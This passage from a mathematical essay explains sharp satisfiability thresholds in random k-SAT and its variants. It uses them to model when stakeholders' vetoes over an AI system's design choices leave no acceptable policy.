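for a constant C that depends on k. For k = 3, the standard deviation of H is at most of order n⁵ᐟ⁶, while H itself is proportional to n. The relative spread shrinks at least as fast as n⁻¹ᐟ⁶, which is slow: this bound falls by half only when n grows 64-fold. For k = 2, the same formula allows a standard deviation proportional to n, so the argument works only from k = 3 upwards.

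The variance bound shows that H is predictable for each large n but, like Friedgut's theorem, does not rule out that H/n drifts as n changes. To rule out drift, OpenAI used Bayati, Gamarnik and Tetali's method of comparing a large formula with two smaller ones.

We can split the variables into two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, then replace the clauses one by one with clauses that take all their variables from a single group, chosen with probability proportional to its size. No replacement makes a solution more likely. For example, if 300 of 1,000 variables are frozen and all 300 are in the first half, a three-variable clause drawn from all the variables leaves no solution with probability 0.0034. A clause restricted to one half has a 50% chance of falling in the first half, where 60% of the variables are frozen. Each of its variables is then frozen to the wrong value with probability 0.3, so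 the clause leaves no solution with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The overall probability is therefore 0.0135, four times as high as for the unrestricted clause. If the frozen variables were spread evenly over the two halves, the two probabilities would be equal. The restricted clause is never less likely to rule out every solution, because xᵏ is a convex function for x ≥ 0.

After all the replacements, the formula consists of two unrelated formulas, one for each group, and it has a solution only if both of them do. The original formula is therefore at least as likely to have a solution as the two smaller ones are to have solutions together. If λₙ is the median of H divided by n, this and the variance bound give

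λₙ₁₊ₙ₂ ≥ min(λₙ₁, λₙ₂) − a small error,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Mathematicians call a property of this kind superadditivity. The error is at most of order (n₁ + n₂)⁻ᵟ, with δ = (k − 2)/(4k), or 1/12 for k = 3.

We can now build a very large formula from blocks of moderate size r by joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on. The blocks roughly double in size each time, so the errors form a shrinking geometric series whose total is at most of order r⁻ᵟ. So if the median density is high for one large r, it can't be much lower for any n above r². It also can't exceed 2ᵏ, because of the first-moment bound. With these two properties, λₙ can't keep swinging between a high value and a low one, so it converges. Its limit is the threshold, and because H stays close to its median, the chance of a solution tends to one below that density and to zero above it.

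The same arithmetic explains Abbe and Montanari's condition. If the window at size n has relative width 1/log n, the errors at successive doublings shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum is infinite. With 1/(log n)¹⁺ᵟ for any positive δ, the sum is finite. Carenini's first bound was therefore narrowly too weak to settle the conjecture, and her second, with a power of n, was more than strong enough.

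### How fast solutions disappear above the threshold

At any fixed density above the threshold, the chance that a random formula has a solution is exponentially small in n. For k = 3, the first-moment bound shows this above 5.19 clauses per variable. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, the chance is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷. Achlioptas and Vorobyev proved the same exponential decline at any density above the predicted value.

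They also proved the stronger result that above the predicted value, except with exponentially small probability, every policy violates at least εn clauses. Here ε > 0 depends on the density. Since the number of clauses is proportional to n, even the best policy violates at least a fixed fraction of them.

This left a gap for small k, where the true threshold might be lower than the prediction. Gamarnik asked whether there is a range of densities where no policy satisfies every clause, or veto, but some policy violates only a vanishing share of them. Panchenko extended an argument OpenAI had used for k = 3 to every k ≥ 3, proving that no such range exists.

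The argument bounds how long deleting variables can delay the point at which a formula runs out of solutions as clauses are added. If some policy violates only r clauses, we can delete one variable from each of them, along with every other clause containing a deleted variable, and the policy satisfies everything that remains. So if a formula has no solution at density a, but some policy violates only r clauses at a higher density b, deleting r variables delays that point by more than (b − a)n clauses. But even the best choice of r deletions delays it on average by at most a constant times n(r/n)¹ᐟ⁶, which is smaller than (b − a)n once r/n is close enough to zero. Therefore, if some policy violates only r clauses at density b, with r/n approaching zero, formulas at density a almost surely have solutions.

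The exponential decline then follows because changing one clause changes the smallest possible number of violations by at most one. For quantities of this kind, a standard inequality bounds the chance that this minimum differs from its mean by t or more. With m clauses, that chance is at most 2exp(−2t²/m). If the best policy violates 2% of the clauses on average, the chance that a formula has a solution is at most 4% with 5,000 clauses and about 10⁻¹⁷ with 50,000.

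If stakeholders' demands did behave like random clauses, the negotiating strategy would depend on whether the ratio of demands to design choices was above or below the threshold. Far above it, the parties would have to drop a number of demands proportional to the number of design choices, so persuading one or two veto holders to give way would not be enough unless they had made a fixed share of all the demands.

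Below the threshold the chance of a deadlock also tends to zero, but not exponentially fast. Eight clauses can happen to forbid all eight combinations of the same three choices, which leaves no acceptable policy however few other clauses there are. When m is proportional to n, the chance of this is of order 1/n¹³, which eventually exceeds any exponentially small probability as n grows. Unlike a deadlock above the threshold, this one is local, and relaxing any one of the eight clauses would resolve it.

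### What the theorem leaves open for small systems

Each step of the proof that Gamarnik presents holds for n above some n₀, but the proof doesn't give values for n₀ or the constants. For k = 3, it shows that H stays within n¹¹ᐟ¹² clauses of its mean, except with probability at most C/n¹ᐟ⁶. Even if C were as small as 1, at n = 1,000 the bound would allow H to be more than 562 clauses from its mean with a probability of up to 32%. Lowering that probability to 10% would take a million variables. The true spread may be much smaller than the proof establishes.

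Very small systems can be far from the limit. With three variables and k = 2, an acceptable policy still exists more often than not after six different clauses. The median clause count at which solutions disappear is therefore at least two per variable, while the threshold for large systems with k = 2 is one.

Whether clauses may repeat does not affect the threshold for large n, but it matters greatly when n is small. With three variables and k = 3, each clause rules out exactly one of the eight policies. If no clause may appear twice, the safe set always becomes empty at the eighth clause, or 2.67 clauses per variable. If clauses may repeat, ruling out all eight policies takes 21.7 draws on average, or 7.2 per variable.

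For an AI system with thirty yes/no design choices, multiplying 30 by 4.267 suggests that about 128 random clauses, each a veto involving three choices, would rule out every policy, but no threshold theorem guarantees this. It takes 161 clauses for the first-moment bound to show that the chance of any acceptable policy remaining is less than one half.

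## How do the breadth and overlap of the vetoes move the limit?

In random k-SAT, every veto has the same breadth, the vetoes are spread evenly over the design choices, and each choice has only two possible values. Real demands need not fit any of these assumptions. The point at which solutions run out can move by orders of magnitude when these assumptions are relaxed, and in some cases the sharp threshold disappears.

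### Flat demands

The narrowest veto concerns a single design choice. A flat demand such as "always keep a log" is a clause with k = 1 and rules out half of all policies. A list of flat demands leaves no acceptable policy exactly when two of them require opposite values for the same choice.

Suppose that each of m flat demands picks one of n choices at random, and then one of its two values. Two given demands contradict each other with probability 1/(2n), since they must land on the same choice and then differ. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of contradictory pairs is about m²/(4n). Basse-O'Connor, Overgaard and Skjøtt (2025), in *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT*, proved that when m grows in proportion to √n, the chance of no contradiction approaches

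exp(−m²/(4n)).

The arithmetic resembles that of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. With 100 design choices, the exact chance that no two demands conflict is 80% for 10 demands, 39% for 20 and 11% for 30.

The chance of no contradiction falls from 90% to 10% as the number of demands rises from about 0.65√n to 3.0√n, nearly a fivefold increase however large n is. Mathematicians call a transition that stays this wide a coarse threshold. For clauses on two or more choices, the ratio between the corresponding numbers of clauses approaches one as n grows.

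With 10,000 design choices, a deadlock becomes more likely than not at about 167 flat demands on single choices. It takes about 10,000 clauses if each involves two choices, and a predicted 42,670 if each involves three. Each further choice per clause roughly doubles the limit.

The budget calculation captures only a small part of the difference between flat and conditional demands. Each flat demand uses ln 2 of a budget of n ln 2, so the break-even number is n, about a fifth of the number for three-choice clauses. But with 100 design choices and 30 flat demands, the chance that any acceptable policy exists is only 11%, even though the expected number of acceptable policies is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. The average is this high because the 11% of cases without a contradiction each leave more than 70 choices free, while the other cases contribute nothing.

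A conditional demand can be met in more than one way. Someone who wants a log only when the system acts without human sign-off can accept a policy with sign-off and no log, so they need not deadlock with someone who opposes logging. If demands did arrive at random, persuading a stakeholder to replace "always" with "unless" would therefore leave far more room for other demands than the share of policies at stake suggests. This helps only when stakeholders disagree, because if nobody objects to logging, any number of unconditional demands for a log can be met together.

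The requirement "Keep a log, and get sign-off before any self-shutdown" mentions three choices but dictates one of them, keeping a log. *Phase Transitions and all that* shows that if some constraints in a random problem with n variables force a variable to be "yes" and others force one to be "no", contradictions appear with constant probability at only around √n constraints. Counting the choices a veto mentions can therefore be misleading if the veto dictates one of them.

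### Flat and conditional demands together

A realistic list would contain both flat demands and three-choice clauses. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues found that, in the limit of large n, three-choice clauses add nothing to the risk from flat demands if there are fewer than 3.145 such clauses per design choice. With 10,000 choices and 100 flat demands, the formula gives a 78% chance of an acceptable policy, and adding 31,000 random three-choice clauses doesn't change that.

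Two-choice clauses do add to the risk, because they link flat demands together. If there are c of them per design choice, with c below one, each value that a demand fixes forces c further values on average, each of which forces c more. A flat demand therefore settles 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c), values in total. Two flat demands now conflict if the chain from one reaches the opposite of the other, so the chance of an acceptable policy becomes

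exp(−m²/(4n(1 − c))).

In the same example, 5,000 two-choice clauses lower the chance from 78% to 61%, and 9,000 lower it to 8%.

The same paper also covers a single party that fixes many choices consistently, as a law might, without regard to anyone else's demands. With a million design choices and three million three-choice clauses, which is well below the predicted threshold, fixing 10,000 choices leaves a 69% chance of an acceptable policy, while fixing 20,000, or 2% of them, leaves 5%. When no acceptable policy remains, it is usually because the party has fixed all three choices in some clause at their forbidden values. If the party fixes f of the n choices, this happens to a given clause with probability (f/2n)³, the same expression that applies to frozen variables. With 20,000 fixed choices, the expected number of such clauses is three, so the chance that there are none is about e⁻³,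 or 5%.

### Vetoes that overlap few others

A deadlock requires demands that interact, so a long list is safe if each veto shares design choices with only a few others. The Lovász local lemma, a basic tool of probability theory, makes this precise. For clauses on k choices, its condition is

e · 2⁻ᵏ(D + 1) ≤ 1,

where D is the largest number of other clauses with which any one clause shares a choice. If the condition holds, some policy satisfies every clause, however many there are and whichever values they forbid. For k = 10, it allows D = 375. For k = 3, it allows only D = 1.

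To see why, suppose each design choice is set by a fair coin toss, so that each clause fails with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If no two clauses shared a choice, all m would hold with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ, which is always positive. When clauses overlap, learning that others hold can make a given clause more likely to fail, but only the clauses that share a choice with it can have this effect directly. There are at most D of these. Suppose each fails with probability at most 1/(D + 1), given that others hold. Then learning that they all hold multiplies the given clause's chance of failure by at most (1 + 1/D)ᴰ, which is always below e. The clause therefore fails with probability at most e · 2⁻ᵏ, which is at most 1/(D + 1) by the condition. By induction, this bound applies however many other clauses are known to hold, so all m clauses hold with probability at least (1 − 1/(D + 1))ᵐ. Since this is positive,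 at least one policy satisfies them all.

Unlike the threshold theorems, the lemma applies to problems of every size and doesn't require demands to be random or independent. Stakeholders who chose forbidden values to try to cause a deadlock would still fail as long as the overlaps stayed within the limit.

The guarantee requires far fewer clauses than random formulas can have and still be satisfiable. The survey *The Lovász Local Lemma* (2026) states that a policy exists if no choice appears in more than 2ᵏ/(ek) clauses, which is 37 for k = 10. Gebauer, Szabó and Tardos (2010), in *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT*, raise this limit to 2ᵏ⁺¹/(e(k + 1)), or 68, by setting each choice with a biased coin. Oddly, the more clauses a value would satisfy, the less likely the coin is to produce it. Since each clause involves ten choices, 68 appearances per choice means at most 6.8 clauses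 per choice. Random formulas with k = 10 remain satisfiable up to about a hundred times that density.

Most of this gap is the difference between random demands and the worst possible arrangement. Gebauer and colleagues constructed deadlocks in which no choice appears in more than about (2/e)(2ᵏ/k) clauses, so the guarantee can rise by at most a fraction that shrinks to zero as k grows. For k = 9, the guarantee covers up to 37 appearances per choice, and Hoory and Szeider showed by computer search that a deadlock exists in which no choice appears more than 52 times.

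For short clauses, a simpler argument guarantees a policy even with more overlap. If every clause has k choices and no choice appears in more than k clauses, the designers can assign each clause a different choice and set that choice to satisfy it. With k = 3, a policy therefore always exists if no choice appears in more than three clauses, but four appearances can be enough for a deadlock. The five vetoes on the grid system share only three choices, so at least two of them cannot have a choice of their own.

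Many clauses that share several choices can be hard to satisfy together, but a single choice shared by every clause need not rule out a solution. Suppose every ten-choice clause mentions human sign-off. If the designers decide to require sign-off, that satisfies some clauses and leaves nine choices in each of the others. The lemma then applies to those clauses if each overlaps at most 187 others on the remaining choices.

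### A few contested choices

Stakeholders are likely to have more demands about logging or human oversight than about obscure technical settings. Non-uniform random k-SAT models this by drawing choice i with probability qᵢ instead of 1/n when forming a clause. Each clause still forbids a random combination of values.

For two-choice clauses, Friedrich and Rothenberger (2019), in *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT*, located the limit exactly. As long as no single choice dominates, in the sense that the largest qᵢ² is a vanishing part of the sum of all of them, there is a sharp threshold at

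m = 1/(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

If there are m clauses and each pick lands on choice i with probability qᵢ, a forced value forces m(q₁² + … + qₙ²) others on average, and contradictions become unavoidable once that number exceeds one. The probabilities are squared because a chain of if-then rules is more likely to reach a contested choice, and more rules lead on from there. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent picks land on the same choice, and its inverse acts as an effective number of choices. When all the qᵢ equal 1/n, the limit is the familiar one clause per choice.

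If a tenth of the choices attract half the attention, spread evenly within each group, the limit falls from n clauses to 0.36n. Splitting each of these contested choices in two would raise the limit to 0.65n, provided each demand concerned only one of the two new choices. For example, the designers might separate logging of routine switching from logging of emergencies. Adding the same number of choices to the less contested group would raise the limit only to 0.364n.

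Attention may also follow a power law, in which the share of choices that appear in x clauses falls in proportion to x⁻ᵝ. Some families of formulas from industrial problems appear to have this pattern. A smaller exponent β means that a few choices attract more of the demands. Friedrich and Rothenberger's theorem gives these limits for two-choice clauses:

| Attention | Limit on the number of clauses | With a million choices | Transition |
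|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | n | 1,000,000 | sharp |
| β = 4 | 0.75n | 750,000 | sharp |
| β = 3 | 4n/ln n | about 290,000 | sharp |
| β = 2.5 | of order n²ᐟ³ | of order 10,000 | coarse |

Below β = 3, the most contested choices dominate the sum. A deadlock then typically comes from four clauses on the two most contested choices, one for each combination of their values. Whether such a group forms early or late depends largely on chance, so the transition is coarse.

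The location is less certain for longer clauses. In *Bounds on the Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Distributed Random SAT*, Friedrich, Krohmer and colleagues (2017) proved that when β is below (2k − 1)/(k − 1), large formulas almost surely have no solution at any fixed clause density, however low. The boundary is 2.5 for k = 3 and about 2.11 for k = 10. Below it, the number of clauses made up entirely of the k most contested choices grows with n, until those clauses forbid all 2ᵏ combinations. *Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Random 2-SAT in Configuration Model* (2019) finds formulas unsatisfiable below the same boundary in a related model that first draws how often each choice appears. The result concerns very large systems, especially for long clauses, because with k = 10 the clauses on the ten most contested choices would have to forbid all 1,024 combinations.

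Above the boundary, solutions exist at low densities and disappear at higher ones, as in the uniform case. Friedrich and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the density at which they disappear. For k = 3 and β = 2.5, the bound is 3.48 clauses per choice, just below the 3.52 at which uniform formulas provably still have solutions. For k = 10 and β = 2.9, it is 702.88, compared with a proven lower bound of 704.94 for uniform formulas. Uneven attention therefore provably lowers the limit in both cases. At k = 10 the reduction is small when attention is mildly uneven, but at β = 2.2 the bound drops to 619, about 13% below the predicted uniform threshold.

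Non-uniform models still decide by coin toss which value each demand forbids, so a heavily contested choice has about equal numbers of demands on each side. Caragiannis, Gravin and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the satisfiability of random 3-SAT formulas with k-wise independent clauses* that these models also ignore the fact that some choices tend to appear in the same demand.

### Choices with more than two options

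Many design choices have more than two settings. A log might cover everything, only emergencies or nothing. Extra options make an acceptable policy more likely when stakeholders rule options out, but less likely when they insist on one. With 100 yes/no choices and 30 random flat demands, an acceptable policy exists 11% of the time. With three options per choice, the chance is about 92% if each of the 30 demands rules out one option, but about 5% if each insists on one.

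Demands that link two choices can also rule out an option by accident. In the standard random models, each constraint concerns two choices with v options each and forbids a random set of the v² combinations. A constraint blocks an option if it forbids that option together with every option of the other choice. Achlioptas, Kirousis and colleagues (1997) found in *Random Constraint Satisfaction* that many of these models become trivially unsolvable as the number of choices grows. If v is fixed and each constraint forbids at least a share 1/v of the combinations, some choice almost surely has every option blocked.

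Yes/no choices show how this happens. Of the six ways to forbid two of the four combinations of two such choices, four rule out one answer to one choice regardless of the other, such as "yes" on the first choice whatever the second one is. These make up two-thirds of the constraints, and they soon contradict each other. A constraint that forbids fewer than v combinations can't rule out an option, because it would have to forbid that option's combinations with all v options of the other choice. Random k-SAT with k ≥ 2 also avoids the problem, because each clause forbids just one combination.

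In another paper with the main title *Random Constraint Satisfaction*, Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001) measured how often fully blocked choices appear as problems grow, when each choice has ten options and every constraint forbids half the combinations. With a constraint between every pair of choices, the share of problems containing a fully blocked choice was 0.05% with 500 choices, 27% with 1,000 and 100% with 1,500. With each choice linked to only 19 others on average, they estimated that problems would need more than 10¹⁷ choices before one in a thousand contained a blocked choice. But by the first-moment bound, large problems of both kinds almost surely have no solution anyway. Blocked choices undermine theorems about the limit of large n much more than they affect systems of realistic size.

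Gent and colleagues also offer a fix, a generator that builds each constraint so that every option of one choice is compatible with at least one option of the other. They proved that the resulting problems are not trivially unsolvable if each constraint forbids at most half the combinations.

Model RB, in which Xu and Li let the number of options grow as v = nᵅ, doesn't need this repair. A constraint blocks an option only if it forbids at least v particular combinations. When a constraint forbids half the combinations of two choices, the chance that it blocks a given option is 1 in 6 if each choice has two options, but only about 1 in 1,700 if each has ten. In Model RB, this chance shrinks so fast that blocked options disappear as n grows.

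The threshold of Model RB is at the break-even point. With N = nᵅⁿ policies on the menu, and constraints that each allow a share p of the combinations, this is

m∗ = αn ln n / ln(1/p).

If there are 100 choices with 100 options each (α = 1), and each constraint forbids half the combinations of options for two choices, the limit is about 664 constraints.

The condition α > 1/k comes from comparing two policies. Two random policies agree on about n¹⁻ᵅ of their n choices, so a random constraint involves only choices where they agree with probability about n⁻ᵅᵏ. The number of constraints is proportional to n ln n, so the expected number of such constraints is of order n¹⁻ᵅᵏ ln n. This vanishes when α > 1/k, so the policies are almost independent. The other condition, p ≥ 1/k, keeps pairs of very similar policies from dominating the calculation. Xu and Li could therefore show that the expected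 square of the number of solutions is close to the square of its expected value, so the number is usually close to its average. Below the break-even point that average is large, so a solution almost surely exists.

When each constraint involves two choices, the condition on α requires more than √n options per choice, or at least 32 for a system with 1,000 choices. *Exact Phase Transitions of Model RB with Slower-Growing Domains* (2020) examines how slowly the number of options can grow while the threshold remains exact.

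The formula also works well for some small problems. For 20 choices with ten options each and 95 constraints on pairs of choices, it predicts that solutions disappear when each constraint forbids about 38% of the combinations. Xu and Li note that Patrick Prosser's experiments found very hard problems at that value, and such problems typically occur where solutions disappear.

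## What changes when stakeholders' vetoes are correlated?

In the model, requirements remain independent of one another even when the breadth of vetoes or the attention each choice attracts changes. Real stakeholders' vetoes may be correlated because they want the same things, react to the same events or compete for the same benefit. Far more policies can pass every veto than the independent model predicts if stakeholders tend to agree, but two who want opposite things can be enough to cause a deadlock.

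### A common factor behind the verdicts

Suppose each of m veto holders gives a policy a score and approves it if the score is positive. Each score combines a common factor V, which all the holders share, with a private factor Eᵢ, which belongs to holder i alone:

score of holder i = √r · V + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ.

V and the private factors are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so any two scores have correlation r. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (Palaisti, 2026) uses this model for borrowers in a loan portfolio. As in the independent model with p = 0.5, each holder approves half of all policies on average.

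When r = 1/2, holder i approves exactly when V is greater than −Eᵢ. The m + 1 variables V, −E₁, …, −Eₘ are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. All m holders approve exactly when V is the largest, which has probability

1/(m + 1).

Twenty veto holders therefore all approve a given policy with probability 1 in 21, compared with about 1 in a million if their verdicts were independent. With 2²⁰ policies to choose from, the expected number that everyone approves rises from one to about 50,000. The number of veto holders at which only one policy is expected to pass rises from 20 to more than a million.

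V is also equally likely to have any other rank among the m + 1 variables, so every number of approvals from 0 to 20 has probability 1/21. Unanimous rejection is as likely as unanimous approval. Palaisti proves that a higher correlation makes both kinds of unanimity more likely if each individual's probability of approval stays the same.

For other values of r, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the chance of unanimous approval as the average of Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r)))ᵐ. Here Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(x) is the chance that such a variable is below x. For twenty holders, this gives:

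| Correlation between scores | How often two holders agree | Chance that all 20 approve | Expected survivors out of 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1 in 2,900 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1 in 328 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 in 21 | 50,000 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1 in 5.5 | 192,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any one pair, since two veto holders would agree on 53% of policies instead of 50%. But it makes the expected number of policies that survive every veto 360 times as large, because it affects all 190 pairs at once.

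Pinasco and colleagues also prove that as m grows, the chance of unanimity falls roughly like

m^(−(1−r)/r),

apart from logarithmic factors. This decline is much slower than the exponential decline of 2⁻ᵐ. At r = 0.5, doubling a large number of holders roughly halves the chance, and at r = 0.2 it divides the chance by about 16. The formula gives the rate of decline for many holders and can be far off as an estimate of the chance itself. With twenty holders and r = 0.2, it gives 1 in 160,000, while the true figure is 1 in 328.

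Correlation matters less when each veto holder rejects few policies. If each of twenty independent holders approves 90% of policies, all twenty approve a given policy 12% of the time. A correlation of 1/2 between their scores raises this to 48%, a fourfold increase. When each holder approves only half of policies, the same correlation raises the chance about 50,000-fold.

### Good policies and bad moods

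These figures concern one policy at a time. Whether any policy survives depends on what the common factor represents.

The correlation might come from the quality of the policy. Some designs for the power-grid controller could be safer, cheaper and easier to audit than others, which would make every stakeholder less likely to veto them. Each policy then has its own V, independent of the others. With r = 1/2 and twenty veto holders, each of the million policies has a 1 in 21 chance of survival, and the probability that all of them fail is about 10⁻²²⁰⁰⁰.

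The common factor could instead be the stakeholders' mood. After a serious blackout, for example, they might all judge every proposal more harshly. A single V then applies to the whole menu, while the private factors still vary from policy to policy. Each policy still has a 1 in 21 chance of unanimous approval, so the expected number of survivors is still about 50,000. But the safe set is empty 49% of the time, compared with 37% for independent verdicts.

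To see why, let u be the chance that a holder approves a policy in a given mood. When r = 1/2, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Given u, the verdicts are independent, so the expected number of survivors is N uᵐ. This falls below one when u is below

N^(−1/m),

which is 1/2 for a million policies and twenty holders. About half of all moods therefore leave no acceptable policy, while the most generous moods leave hundreds of thousands and account for most of the average.

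A shared mood also removes the sudden transition. With independent verdicts, the chance of an empty safe set rises from 10% to 90% within a span of four to five veto holders. With a shared mood, the same rise stretches from about six holders to about 137. With forty holders, an acceptable policy exists in about one case in a million if verdicts are independent, but in 30% of cases if the holders share a mood.

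The best remedy also depends on the common factor. If it is the quality of the policy, adding policies gives designers more chances to find a good one. If it is the veto holders' shared mood, doubling the menu from one million to two million policies lowers the chance of deadlock only from 49% to 47%. Asking the same holders again later, when their mood is independent of the first, would lower the chance of deadlock on both occasions to 24%.

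In random k-SAT, similar policies tend to survive together even though the clauses are independent. *Solution Independence and Poisson Limits in Random K-SAT with Growing Width* (2026) shows that this effect disappears at the break-even point only when the number of choices per clause exceeds log₂ n by an amount that grows without limit as n, the number of design choices, increases. For 1,000 design choices, log₂ n is about ten, which suggests that each clause must involve well over ten choices. Narrower demands would leave policies correlated even if the stakeholders never influenced one another.

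### Demands that lean the same way

Stakeholders may also share preferences about individual design choices. Suppose each choice has a popular value and an unpopular one. Whenever a clause involves a choice, it forbids the popular value with probability w and the unpopular value otherwise. Ordinary random k-SAT has w = 1/2. If w = 0, the policy that takes the popular value for every choice satisfies all the clauses, however many there are.

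Larsson and Markström (2019), in *Biased random k-SAT*, proved that the threshold for two-choice clauses is exactly

1/(4w(1 − w))

clauses per choice. A slight lean barely matters: with w = 0.45 the threshold is 1.01, compared with 1 for balanced demands. It reaches 2.8 when w is 10% and 25 when w is 1%. For clauses on k ≥ 3 choices, Larsson and Markström proved that the threshold grows like 1/wᵏ⁻¹ as w approaches zero, up to a constant factor. With three choices per clause, halving an already small share of contrary demands therefore makes room for roughly four times as many clauses.

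If one veto holder rejects only policies that another already rejects, the first holder's veto doesn't shrink the safe set, so the break-even formula should count distinct requirements instead of signatures.

### What pairs of stakeholders can hide

Testing for correlation by comparing stakeholders two at a time can miss dependence among larger groups, even when the comparisons are perfectly accurate.

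Suppose three veto holders' verdicts can be related in one of two ways. In the first case, either all three approve a policy or exactly one does. In the second, either nobody approves it or exactly two do. Each case has four possible combinations of verdicts, all equally likely. In both cases, each holder approves half of all policies and each pair jointly approves a quarter, just as if the verdicts were independent. Yet all three approve a quarter of policies in the first case and none in the second.

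*Exact expressions for the maximal probability* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the largest share of policies that all holders can approve when every pair of holders is independent. For twenty holders who each approve half of all policies, the maximum is 1/22, almost the same as in the common-factor model with r = 1/2. This maximum is reached when, out of every 22 policies, one has twenty approvals, ten have nine, and eleven have ten, with the nine or ten approving holders chosen at random for each policy.

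The minimum is zero. Suppose 7, 10 or 13 of the twenty holders, chosen at random, approve each policy, with probabilities 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. Every pair of holders is again exactly independent, but no policy has all twenty approvals. Data on all 190 pairs therefore cannot show whether a menu has about 48,000 expected survivors or none.

Checking larger groups for independence narrows the range slowly. Berend and colleagues cite an upper bound on the probability of unanimity when verdicts are independent within every group of t holders. For twenty holders, the bound is 1/211 when t = 4 and 1/21,700 when t = 10. Even when every group of ten is independent, the bound allows 48 expected survivors among roughly a million policies, where full independence predicts one.

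In *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion*, Linial and Nisan studied how to estimate the size of a union of sets from the sizes of their overlaps. Here, each set contains the policies that one veto holder rejects, and the union contains every policy that at least one holder rejects. They found that with m sets, the estimate becomes reliable only when it uses overlaps of about √m sets at a time. For 100 holders, that means groups of ten, of which there are about 17 trillion. Even a good estimate may be too rough to show whether the union covers the entire menu.

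Another possible check is whether the holders' demands are compatible, rather than how often the holders agree. Trevisan (1997), in *On Local versus Global Satisfiability*, considers lists of clauses in which every group of a given size can be satisfied together. Some policy satisfies at least 61.8% of the clauses if every pair is compatible, and at least two-thirds if every group of three is. Trevisan proved that as the groups grow, this guarantee approaches three-quarters and never exceeds it. So even if every group of a hundred clauses is compatible, it may be impossible to satisfy much more than three-quarters of the full list.

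For demands that two settings differ, the corresponding limit is one-half. Such demands conflict when they form a loop with an odd number of links. For example, if A must differ from B, B from C, and C from A, two values are not enough to satisfy all three. Trevisan's construction removes all short loops, so every small group of demands is compatible, but it leaves so many long loops that no assignment satisfies much more than half the demands.

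### Clauses that are only partly independent

The same problem affects the satisfiability threshold. Caragiannis and colleagues studied random 3-SAT formulas in which each clause is uniformly random and any t clauses are independent, but larger groups may be correlated in any way. Ordinary random 3-SAT is one of many distributions that meet this condition.

For t = 2, Caragiannis and colleagues constructed a distribution of formulas that typically have one clause for every group of three design choices. With 1,000 choices, that is about 166 million clauses, compared with a predicted threshold of 4,267 for fully independent clauses. The probability that the formula has no solution is still only 1 in 166 million. For t = 3, a similar distribution allows a third as many clauses, and the formula has a solution with probability about two-thirds or more.

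Pairwise independence is enough to make deadlock likely once a formula has enough clauses. There are 8M possible clauses, where M is the number of groups of three choices. If some policy satisfies the whole formula, none of the M clauses that would reject it can appear, so the remaining clauses must repeat more often than usual. But pairwise independence fixes the expected number of identical pairs, because that number depends only on pairs of clauses. Formulas with solutions must therefore be rare when there are many clauses. Caragiannis and colleagues bound their probability by 56M/m, where m is the number of clauses in the formula. This bound falls to one-third when m reaches 168M, which is 21 times the number of possible clauses.

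With t = 4, the number of clauses that forces a deadlock among n design choices falls from order n³ to at most order n². With m clauses, the probability of a solution is at most 4,288n²/m, as long as m is no greater than √10 · n⁵ᐟ². For larger m, the proof discards the extra clauses. Because the constant is so large, the bound is above one, and therefore uninformative, when there are fewer than about 1.8 million design choices.

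Correlation can also cause deadlocks much earlier. Caragiannis and colleagues guarantee a solution with probability at least two-thirds only up to

n^(1−1/t)/12

clauses. With a million design choices, this is 83 clauses for t = 2 and about 2,600 for t = 4. Fully independent clauses provably leave a solution up to about 3.5 million.

The guarantee works because a deadlock requires a loop of clauses, each sharing a choice with the next. Without a loop, some clause always has a choice that no other remaining clause uses. The designers can set that choice to satisfy the clause, remove the clause and repeat. A long loop contains a chain of t clauses, and t-wise independence makes both such chains and short loops rare when there are few clauses.

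Caragiannis and colleagues also sketch a distribution whose formulas would usually deadlock with a number of clauses proportional to n¹⁻¹ᐟᵗ, which would make the guarantee nearly the best possible. The distribution places a small, dense set of contradictory clauses inside a formula that otherwise looks random. They have not proved that every detail of the construction works.

### A hidden policy that every veto allows

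The distributions that keep solutions for so long have a planted solution, a policy chosen in advance that every clause allows. The construction for t = 2 picks this policy by tossing a coin for each design choice. It then writes one clause for each group of three choices. Each clause forbids one of the eight possible combinations, picked at random from the four that differ from the planted policy on either one or all three choices, so the planted policy always passes.

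A single clause gives no evidence that a hidden policy exists. The policy is itself random, so each of the eight combinations is equally likely to be the forbidden one, as in an ordinary random clause. Two clauses on different groups of choices give no evidence either. Each involves a choice that the other doesn't, and the hidden policy's value for that choice is random and independent of the rest, so the two forbidden combinations are independent.

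This still differs from truly independent clauses, two of which would sometimes involve the same three choices. To match that frequency, the construction occasionally puts every clause on the same three choices and forbids combinations at random. These rare formulas usually have no solution, but including them makes every pair of clauses exactly independent.

Certain groups of four clauses provide evidence that a hidden policy exists, without identifying it. For example, four clauses might involve the choices (a, b, g), (a, b, h), (d, f, g) and (d, f, h), so that each choice appears twice. Each forbidden combination differs from the hidden policy on an odd number of its three choices, so the total number of differences across the four clauses is even. The hidden policy's value for each choice counts twice and cancels out, so this constrains the forbidden combinations whatever the hidden policy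 is. Any three of them leave only four of the eight possibilities for the last one.

The proof for t = 4 counts the groups of four clauses that overlap in this way and forbid the same value wherever they share a choice. If a large formula with many clauses has a solution, this count is at least about 1.2% above its expected value. Since 4-wise independence fixes the expected value, formulas with solutions must be rare.

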